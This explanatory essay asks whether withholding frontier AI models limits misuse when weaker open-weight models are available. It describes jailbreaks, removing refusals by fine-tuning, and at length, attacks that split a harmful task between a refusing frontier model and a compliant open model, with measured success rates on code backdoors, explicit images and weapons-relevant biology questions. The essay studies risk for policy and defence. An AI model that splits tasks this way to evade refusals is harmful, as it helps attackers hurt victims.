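# Does Withholding Frontier AI Models Still Limit Misuse When Weaker Open Models Are Available?

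## What does it mean to withhold a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly sell access without releasing the model itself. Customers send requests over the internet, the model runs on machines that the company or its cloud partners control, and customers receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model (an open model, for short) publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the frontier.

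A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help either the hospital or a blackmailer. Developers and, since 2026, the US government have therefore tried to keep frontier models' most dangerous abilities from attackers while letting the public use the models for nearly everything else. The policy's obvious weakness is that an attacker refused by a frontier model can download a weaker open model that is more compliant. How much this matters depends first on what developers withhold and how they withhold it.

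### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

A developer that runs its own model can use several measures, commonly called safeguards, to stop harmful requests. It can train the model to refuse them. It can add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. It can also monitor how accounts behave over time and ban those that misuse the model.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, and the developer has to choose which error it prefers. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models. A programmer debugging her own code may be blocked as a result, but a trick that gets slightly past the classifier tends to unlock something harmless.

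A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers requests it should refuse. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Many unlock a single behaviour of little use to an attacker, some unlock a single harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, though Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so a failure rate of 8.5% would be large if trained refusals were the only safeguard. Classifiers and account monitoring are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse.

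Publishing the weights undoes most of this. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. The developer then has no account to ban and no record of requests to inspect. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. The developer also cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that after publication the law can still reduce the risk only at the right chokepoints, meaning ingredients or steps that an attacker needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

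### Three degrees of withholding

The mildest degree of withholding is safeguarded release, in which anyone may use the model but it refuses or blocks harmful requests. Anthropic released Fable 5 this way on June 9, 2026, and rated it above every model it had previously made generally available. Under gated release, only approved users may use the model or its riskier functions. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 this way on the same day, to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards, so a developer can apply two degrees of withholding to one system at once. The strictest degree is non-release, in which nobody outside the developer, or outside a permitted country, may use the model.

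Non-release has the longest history of the three. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published a replica. GPT-2 was weak by present standards, and the outcome mattered little.

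The stakes were much higher with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and did not put on general sale. The model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses them). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic had not trained the model to do any of this, and the ability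 came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, other developers who improve their models at ordinary programming should expect the same ability to emerge, whether or not they want it.

Anthropic limited the model to members of a defensive programme, Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. The launch partners were large technology and security companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source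 security groups.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit. First, it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less risky model first. Second, it wanted to give defenders a head start. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired in April, and Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers were careless about release. Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long" before others had the same ability, perhaps including some with no commitment to safety. On this reasoning, limiting access is meant to give defenders a preparation window, the time they have before a withheld capability becomes available without safeguards.

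On June 2, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, subject to security requirements, adding to the roughly 50 that already had it, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations had lobbied the company for access for two months, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Restricting access in this way keeps out defenders as well as attackers, and lets a private company decide who belongs in each group.

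### The directive of June 12, 2026

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

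The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, which amounted to worldwide non-release.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute, but argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It wrote that no frontier developer could release anything new under that standard. Its later tests gave some support to this objection, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from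 the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model tested could reproduce the single exploit, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This argument rests on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what was already possible without it. It seems to me a fair answer as far as the Amazon report goes, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they lacked.

 

(Correction: the phrase "it seems to me-too models a fair answer" in the sentence above is a slip and should read "it seems a fair answer".)

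It does not settle what a wider jailbreak would have unlocked, which may have been the government's real worry.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more ordinary coding and debugging. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while access to Mythos 5 remained restricted.

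It is unclear whether the government could lawfully do this again. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it novel to treat access to a hosted model as an export. In three earlier advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would grant the power that the letter relied on. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

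The directive also could not restrict open models. On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, read this as a response to the ban and argue that denying access drives foreign users towards Chinese open models. Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the ban can have affected at most the timing and marketing of the release. Their broader point about trust is harder to dismiss, since customers abroad had just seen a product withdrawn in one evening.

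### What the laboratories withhold at the end of 2026

Anthropic kept its two-level arrangement in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, offering one underlying model on two sets of terms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted through a verification programme for security teams or one for life scientists. The security programme has had three tiers of access since October, and the members of Project Glasswing are moving into one of them. Vetted security teams can also use Anthropic's less capable models with fewer requests blocked.

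OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it may not deploy a highly capable model until it has sufficiently minimised the model's risks, and models at the "Critical" level also require safeguards during development. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then released it broadly on September 3. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported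 that OpenAI conceded the limits would also block some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities.

Both companies, then, hold back particular functions and sell the rest, which is nearly everything. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks on Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the gated model scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%, and the difference comes from tasks where the safeguards intervened. An attacker with an ordinary account can therefore use almost the full general ability of a frontier model, as long as each request looks harmless.

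Open models could undermine this arrangement in two ways. An open model may be a substitute, doing the whole task in place of the frontier model. Withholding then works only during the open-model lag, the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an open model of similar ability. Or an open model may be a complement, doing the part of a task that a safeguarded frontier model refuses while the frontier model does the rest. A complement can be much weaker than the frontier model, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for open models to catch up. But the attacker does need some access to the frontier model, which safeguarded release provides and non-release does not.

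## How can a weaker open model add to a frontier model instead of replacing it?

To plant a deliberate flaw in a program, an attacker first needs a useful, working program. This is fairly hard to write, but programmers ask AI models for such programs all the time. Adding the flaw is much easier, though a well-trained model will refuse to help with it. An attacker with access to both kinds of model can have a frontier model write the program and an open model add the flaw.

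Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine a hard part that looks harmless with an easy part that is openly harmful. The frontier model can do the hard part, and it answers because the request looks ordinary. The open model can do the harmful part, and its refusals are weak or somebody has removed them. When the task was to plant flaws in code, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's open Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither got much above 3% alone.

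Attackers can also practise on an open model by looking for weaknesses that a similar closed model shares, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises. This helps them only if they eventually get past the frontier model's safeguards. Dividing the work between the two models, by contrast, works even if the frontier model refuses every harmful request, because it receives only requests that its developer wants it to answer.

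### The attacker, formally

Jones and colleagues define an attacker who has a set of models, M, and a test, r. The test gives 1 if an output is the harmful thing the attacker wants (say, a program that runs and contains the flaw) and 0 if it isn't. At each turn, the attacker reviews all earlier prompts and outputs, chooses one model from M and writes a prompt for it. The attacker wins if an output passes the test within N turns.

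Developers have usually tested models one at a time. Jones and colleagues likewise call a model safe for a task if it fails the task by itself. A frontier model can be safe in this sense because it refuses, and an open model because it isn't capable enough. But neither reason prevents an attacker from completing the task by using both models together.

The definition must also require that the attacker be unable to do the work alone. Otherwise, an attacker who can already produce the harmful output could ask a model to copy it and count as successful without gaining anything. Jones and colleagues argue that this condition holds when the models are better at the task than any human, and also when the attacker wants to automate the misuse and has to fix a strategy in advance. For example, a fraudster who can write one convincing message still needs help to write a million of them.

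### Why inspecting each answer is not enough

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper on the limits of filtering language models, that no filter on single answers can be enough to stop all this, however strict it is. They treat a filter as a rule that leaves a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set, and otherwise replaces it with something permitted, such as a refusal. At best, the rule guarantees that each answer is permitted, but a user may still combine several permitted answers into something that isn't.

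A forbidden text consists of smaller expressions arranged in some structure, and each expression may be harmless by itself. A user can ask for the expressions in separate conversations, from separate accounts or from different companies' models, so that no filter has access to the structure. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the innocent example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Glukhov and colleagues call the malicious version a mosaic prompt. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea, in which robots that may not harm humans each carry out one innocent-looking step of a poisoning.

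Taken to the extreme, the argument applies to almost any filter. Every text breaks down into letters, and a model that could not produce letters would be useless. Even if a filter allowed only two outputs, a user could get a forbidden answer in binary, one digit per conversation, as long as nothing blocked the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst cases. Anyone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already know the text. The argument matters in practice only when the pieces tell the attacker something new and the attacker knows how they fit together. Whether both conditions hold varies by task.

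An open model makes both conditions easier to meet. In a mosaic prompt, every piece has to be permitted. Jones and colleagues also allow openly harmful pieces that are easy enough for the open model, so an attacker can complete more tasks. In some of their experiments, the open model also chose which harmless questions to ask and combined the answers, so the attacker did not need to know how the task was structured.

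Liao and colleagues considered what happens as the model answering the harmless questions improves. Let R be the probability that k permitted answers combine into something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly, and let Δ measure how far the real model falls short of the ideal one on each question. They proved that

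|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As Δ shrinks, R must approach R*. A better model therefore creates no risk of this kind if the training data lack the ingredients. If the ingredients are scattered through the data, a good enough model will supply them about as well as the ideal model would.

The bound is a weak numerical guarantee because Δ adds up over the whole answer. For five answers of 500 tokens (word fragments) each, a shortfall of only 0.01 per token makes Δ equal to 5 for each answer and the bound about 3.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so that bound rules out nothing. The theorem explains why general improvement could help attackers, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

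### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows when an open model helps most. Suppose an attacker must complete both a hard part and a harmful part of a task. The frontier model does the hard part with probability F = 0.9 and always refuses the harmful part. The open model does the hard part with probability W and the harmful part with probability m. An attacker with both models then succeeds with probability F × m, compared with W × m for an attacker with only the open model.

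Uplift is how much access to a given model raises an attacker's chance of success. The frontier model's uplift here is the difference between the two results, (F − W) × m.

| Open model | W | m | Both models | Open model alone | Uplift from the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor at both parts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Good at the harmful part only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
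| Fair at the hard part too | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Almost as good as the frontier model | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The table's rows follow open models as they improve. At first, the open model can't do even the easy part reliably, so the frontier model's help is mostly wasted. Uplift peaks when the open model has mastered the harmful part but still fails at the hard one, then declines as it learns to do the hard part too. The open model changes from a complement to the frontier model into a substitute for it, and in the third row it is partly both.

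The fall in uplift does not make potential victims safer. An attacker with both models succeeds with probability 0.72 in each of the last three rows. Uplift falls only because the probability of success without the frontier model rises from 0.08 to 0.68.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift in almost the same way, as the success rate of an attack using the strong model minus the success rate of the weak model alone. They point out that if a test's tasks are easy enough for the weak model to solve, W is high and the measured uplift will be small, however much the strong model would help with harder tasks.

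### What detection changes

So far, using the frontier model has had no downside for the attacker. Suppose instead that the developer catches half of the attackers who use it, and that those attackers achieve nothing, perhaps because the police arrest them. The chance of success with both models then falls from 0.72 to 0.36. At W = 0.6, the open model alone gives a 0.48 chance, so a sensible attacker would use only the open model. At W = 0.1, the open model alone gives only a 0.08 chance, so the attacker would still do better using both.

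In general, attackers no longer gain from combining the models once the developer catches more than 1 − W/F of them. This threshold is 89% at W = 0.1, 33% at W = 0.6 and about 6% at W = 0.85. Monitoring can therefore drive attackers away more easily when they have less need of the frontier model.

The result depends heavily on what happens to attackers who are caught. If the developer only closes their accounts, they can fall back on the open model. At W = 0.6, the half who avoid detection then succeed with probability 0.72 and the half who are caught with probability 0.48, for an average of 0.60. Trying the frontier model is still worthwhile for an attacker, since being caught leaves them no worse off than if they had used only the open model.

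### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that success at one part is independent of success at the other. A single model's successes may well be correlated, because some tasks are easier than others in both parts. With W = 0.6 and m = 0.8, the open model's chance of completing both parts can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, depending on how much its successes overlap. If the two models together still reach 0.72, uplift is between 0.12 and 0.32.

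Handing work from one model to the other can also lower the chance of success. An open model may struggle to alter a complicated program that it could not have written. If m fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when the open model had to work on the frontier model's output, the pair would succeed with probability 0.45, less than the open model's probability of success working alone, W = 0.6.

Attackers can also usually try more than once. At W = 0.1 and m = 0.8, three independent attempts raise the open model's chance of at least one success from 0.08 to 0.22 and the pair's from 0.72 to 0.98, so uplift grows from 0.64 to 0.76. After ten attempts, the open model alone reaches 0.57 and uplift falls to 0.43. After fifty, uplift is below 0.02. Repeated attempts can thus make up for a weaker model, but only if failures set the attacker back little, the attacker can recognise a success, and the open model fails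 by chance rather than because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

The attacker's own skill can raise or lower uplift. Someone who can already do the hard part nine times out of ten gains nothing from a frontier model that does no better. If an attacker can do only the harmful part but always succeeds at it, the frontier model raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, and the attacker doesn't need the open model. This is another case of the mosaic prompt, with a person putting the pieces together. Any figure for uplift therefore describes a particular kind of attacker. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make this explicit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They set rules for who counts as a non-expert and compare the model's help with that of public tools alone.

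The most important assumption is that the task can be split between the two models. In some tasks the hard part is itself openly harmful, so the frontier model refuses the step the attacker needs it for, and an open model that can do only easy things can't help. If 30% of the harmful tasks in some field split neatly and the rest don't split at all, the average uplift at W = 0.1 and m = 0.8 is about 0.19 instead of 0.64. The share of real attacks that can be split has to be measured, and it will differ between fields such as fraud and weapons development.

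### What each degree of withholding can still achieve

Under safeguarded release, everyone can use the frontier model for the hard part, so how much its refusals reduce misuse depends on the open model. Suppose that without safeguards the frontier model would also do the harmful part with probability 0.9, giving an attacker who used it alone a 0.81 probability of success. If the best open model has m = 0.1 and W = 0.1, refusals cut that probability to 0.09. If m is 0.8, they cut it only to 0.72. The frontier model refuses just as reliably in both cases, but the better open model removes most of the benefit of those refusals.

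If the developer doesn't release its model, the attacker has only the open one, so at W = 0.1 and m = 0.8 the chance of success is 0.08. That figure assumes that no other strong model is for sale. If a rival company sells one that does the hard part with probability 0.7, the attacker uses that and succeeds with probability 0.56. F depends on the best model the attacker can get, so a developer acting alone may achieve little even by not releasing its model at all.

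Gating a whole model has the same effect on outsiders as not releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI now mostly gate only particular functions. This still limits misuse when the hard part of a task is gated, such as writing an advanced exploit, but it does little when the hard part is ordinary programming or analysis.

A substitute weakens all three degrees. At W = 0.85, the open model alone gives the attacker 0.68, and no decision about access to the frontier model can lower that figure. An attacker may also be able to turn a complement into a substitute. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes training an open model on a frontier model's harmless answers, after which the open model no longer needs the frontier model. This raises W, and closing the attacker's account afterwards does not lower it.

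### How can a model that always refuses add risk?

Marginal risk is only the harm that a model adds, whereas absolute risk is the total danger from some kind of misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers judge open models by their marginal risk compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that repeats facts anyone can find on Wikipedia, for instance, adds little danger.

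Uplift is one part of marginal risk. If a hundred people attempt the same attack, an uplift of 0.64 means about 64 more successes, but the harm also depends on how much damage each success does, whether more people try because the attack is easier, and what defenders do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask analysts to name the threat and the attackers, and to describe the existing risk and defences, before looking for evidence of added risk. They then ask analysts to assess how easily new defences could be built and to state the remaining uncertainties.

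The same comparison applies to a closed frontier model. In the worked example, the frontier model refuses every harmful request, so an attacker who has only that model always fails, and a developer testing it alone would find no risk. But if an open model with W = 0.1 and m = 0.8 is already available, releasing the frontier model raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.08 to 0.72, which is a large marginal risk.

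*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much a weaker model learns from a stronger one. It compares the probability the weaker model gives to the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question before and after consulting the stronger model. If that probability rises from p to q, the leaked information is q × log(q/p). Multiplying by q gives less weight to gains that leave the correct answer unlikely. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first counts as a hundred times larger. The paper also proves that limiting this leakage by any mechanism makes the model less useful to honest users, because the same facts are useful to them and to attackers.

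The order of release matters too. If the frontier model comes out before any useful open model exists, it adds nothing to the attacker's chance of success at first. When the open model appears, that chance jumps from 0 to 0.72, even though the frontier model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep reassessing a model for as long as they sell it. Each developer can also blame the other. Removing the frontier model would lower the attacker's chance by 0.64, and removing the open model would lower it by 0.72. These reductions add up to 1.36, far more than the attacker's total chance of 0.72. Marginal risk measures how a decision about one model would change the risk, given everything else, but it can't be used to divide responsibility between two models that an attacker needs together.

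Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without any language models. Against that baseline, with no other means of attack, the two models in the example together add 0.72. A developer who includes existing open models in the baseline would report 0.24 for the frontier model at W = 0.6, and 0.04 at W = 0.85. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns of a "boiling frog" effect when companies judge themselves against one another in this way, because each step can look small while the total keeps growing.

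An open model far below the frontier can still greatly increase an attacker's chance of success when combined with a frontier model. In the first two rows of the table, W = 0.1, but the open model's improvement at the harmful part alone raises the attacker's chance with both models from 0.09 to 0.72. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and models that exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive scrutiny. This common view is sensible if open models matter only as substitutes, but a test that compared the open model only with the frontier would miss the improvement that helped the attacker most.

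## What evidence is there that attackers gain from combining models?

The worked example used invented numbers, but Jones and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024, with models that are now far behind both the frontier and the best open models. They had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class and, for each problem, three security flaws that a careful programmer would avoid. In each of the 300 resulting cases, the request to the frontier model left out the flaw, which the open model then added.

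In this test, Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Opus alone never succeeded, because it nearly always refused. Llama alone succeeded in 2% of cases when the researchers asked for the flawed program outright, and in 3.3% when it first wrote the sound program and then edited it. The 3.3% is the more useful comparison because Llama also worked in two steps there, so the gain came from adding a better model rather than from splitting the job. Splitting the job without a better model lowered the scores of two other open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, by seven to nine points.

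The gain varied widely between open models. The table shows each open model's better result on its own, then its results when combined with the cheapest and the most capable Claude 3 models.

| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
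| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Mixtral succeeded 25% of the time alone, and gained only six percentage points from Opus and nothing from Haiku. Mistral 7B had almost the same success rate alone but gained 25 points. So how well a model does alone doesn't predict how much help it can use, and Mixtral's ability to do much of the hard part itself doesn't fully explain its small gain. Mixtral may have been worse at editing code that another model had written, though the overall success rates aren't enough to confirm this.

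If Anthropic had withheld Opus and sold only Haiku, an attacker combining Haiku with Llama 2 70B would still have succeeded 39.0% of the time. For problems of this difficulty, the attacker needed a model that could program competently, and Haiku, the cheapest one on sale, met that need.

The same approach worked on images. DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's image generator, refused to depict nudity, while the open Stable Diffusion v1.5 complied but produced unrealistic pictures. When Stable Diffusion edited harmless pictures made by DALL-E 3, 14% of the results were convincing explicit images of people in ordinary activities, compared with at most 4% for either model alone. The combined rate was 30% for people in impossible settings, such as eating lunch in space (at most 2% for either model alone), and 54% for people doing yoga on a beach (at most 12%).

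Some tasks have no obvious split between the two models, so Jones and colleagues also let the open model look for one. Given a hacking task, the open model wrote related but harmless programming tasks, a Claude model solved them, and the open model used the solutions as examples. Over 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus. Mistral 7B stayed below 7% whichever Claude model helped it. In the last test, on tweets meant to turn particular readers against a politician, Opus and Mistral 7B again did better together, and the benefit was largest when the same tweets had to work on two readers at once. But GPT-4 simulated the readers, so it is unknown whether the tweets would have swayed real people.

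GPT-4 also judged whether each program would run and whether it contained the flaw, because paying security experts to check about 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. A grader like this might favour tidy programs, which would inflate the scores of any pair that included Claude, and Claude had also written the problems. Still, the bias would have to be very large to explain the rise from 3% to 43%, and the image test, which the researchers graded themselves without knowing which model had made each picture, also favoured combining models.

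Another objection, from Brown and colleagues, is that later frontier models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks from the 2024 study. If a frontier model will do the harmful task when asked, the attacker doesn't need a second model. A convincing test therefore needs tasks that frontier models refuse and open models can't yet do.

### A harder test with biology questions

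Finding such tasks took a lot of work. Brown and colleagues started from a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them to be more dangerous. They kept a question only if three capable models that seldom refuse agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and two weaker open models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the questions met all three conditions, leaving 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

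In the main test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the attacker. It turned each question into several harmless-looking ones, sent them to a frontier model, and used the replies to choose an answer. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when the researchers asked it directly, while Qwen got 50.6% right using GPT-5's replies.

The difference between those two figures overstates what the attacker gained. GPT-5 scored almost nothing because it refused, while guessing among four options would score 25%. When Qwen wrote and answered all the smaller questions by itself, it scored between about 28% and 33%. GPT-5's help therefore added roughly 20 points, which is still a large gain for a model that could do little better than guess.

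GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of Qwen's smaller questions, so it refused many requests that were supposed to look innocent. Qwen's questions could be improved, however. Further training on harmless examples and a larger number of questions had already raised Qwen's result from 45.3% to 50.6% with GPT-5 and from 52.0% to 68.8% with OpenAI's o3.

Brown and colleagues also compared combining models with four kinds of jailbreak. Against GPT-5, the best jailbreak got correct answers to 18.7% of the questions, compared with 50.6% for combining models. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two approaches were about equal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak and 88.7% under the best jailbreaks, while the combination reached 82.0%. Attackers therefore had the most reason to combine models when the frontier model refused reliably.

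Combining models can also worsen results. On the original weapons questions, which frontier models answer willingly, breaking a question into pieces gave worse results than asking it directly. The gain on the harder questions therefore came from getting around refusals.

### What happens when the open model is stronger

Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good home computer. The researchers repeated the biology test with four much larger open models.

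| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5 added 37 points to Llama's score, 10 to Qwen2.5-72B's and none to Qwen3-235B's. Part of Llama's gain came from refusing fewer questions. Meta had trained Llama to refuse dangerous questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Combined with GPT-5, Llama could reach an answer through harmless questions, so it refused less often. An attacker could instead remove Llama's refusals by further training, without GPT-5. If Llama then scored 68% alone, as Qwen2.5-72B did, and still scored 71% with GPT-5, the gain would shrink from 37 points to 3. Refusals also lowered Kimi K2's score when it was used alone.

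The Qwen figures are better evidence about ability, but they also have weaknesses. The test had only 50 questions, so each counts for two points, and Qwen3-235B's gain of zero has a reported margin of six points either way. The test also used only questions on which three models, one of them a Qwen3 model, agreed on the answer. This may have raised the score Qwen3-235B got without help and left less room for GPT-5 to improve it. The researchers also put less effort into tuning the attack for the large models than for the small one, and expected that more effort would raise the combined scores.

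Brown and colleagues discarded the questions that small models could usually answer, so all these figures describe tasks slightly too hard for small models. They can't show how common such tasks are among the things attackers want to do. The gain was smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because frontier models refused fewer of them.

Answering four-option multiple-choice questions is also very different from carrying out a biological project, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect stand-in for a person without expertise who consults a frontier model. That seems reasonable for representing the person's lack of knowledge, but much less so for laboratory work, where a person can make mistakes that no multiple-choice test would reveal.

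### Does uplift rise and then fall?

The two studies broadly fit the rise and fall of uplift that the worked example predicts. In the programming test, uplift rose with model size. The two smaller Llama 2 models gained 4 and 11 points from the best Claude partner, while the 70B version gained 39. The smaller models gained less because they seldom managed to turn good code into flawed code that still worked. Uplift fell with model size in the biology test, where GPT-5's help raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 20 points, Qwen2.5-72B's by about 10, and Qwen3-235B's by no measurable amount.

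This evidence is suggestive, but the two halves of the curve come from different tasks. To check the prediction properly, researchers would have to test one series of open models, with their refusals removed, on the same tasks, from near-total failure to near-total success, and score the harmless and harmful parts separately.

In the worked example, the pair's chance of success stays the same as the open model improves at the hard part, but in the biology test, the combined score rose from about 51% with the small Qwen to 78% with Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model presumably wrote better questions and used the replies better. Stronger open models can therefore make a combination more dangerous even while the frontier model's measured contribution shrinks.

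Whether an open model still gains also depends on which frontier model it queries. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5 but 12 points from Gemini 2.5, which refused far less. So a developer that tightens refusals may send attackers to a competitor. In this case, attackers might not have needed to combine models, since a jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did about as well as the best combination in the table.

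Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training an open model on harmless outputs from frontier models closed about 40% of the open model's gap to an unrestricted frontier model in a test of hazardous chemistry.

The best open models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in these tests. Many would probably answer the 50 biology questions without help, and a repeat of the test would then show little uplift. That result would not measure how much today's frontier models add on problems that are hard for today's open models.

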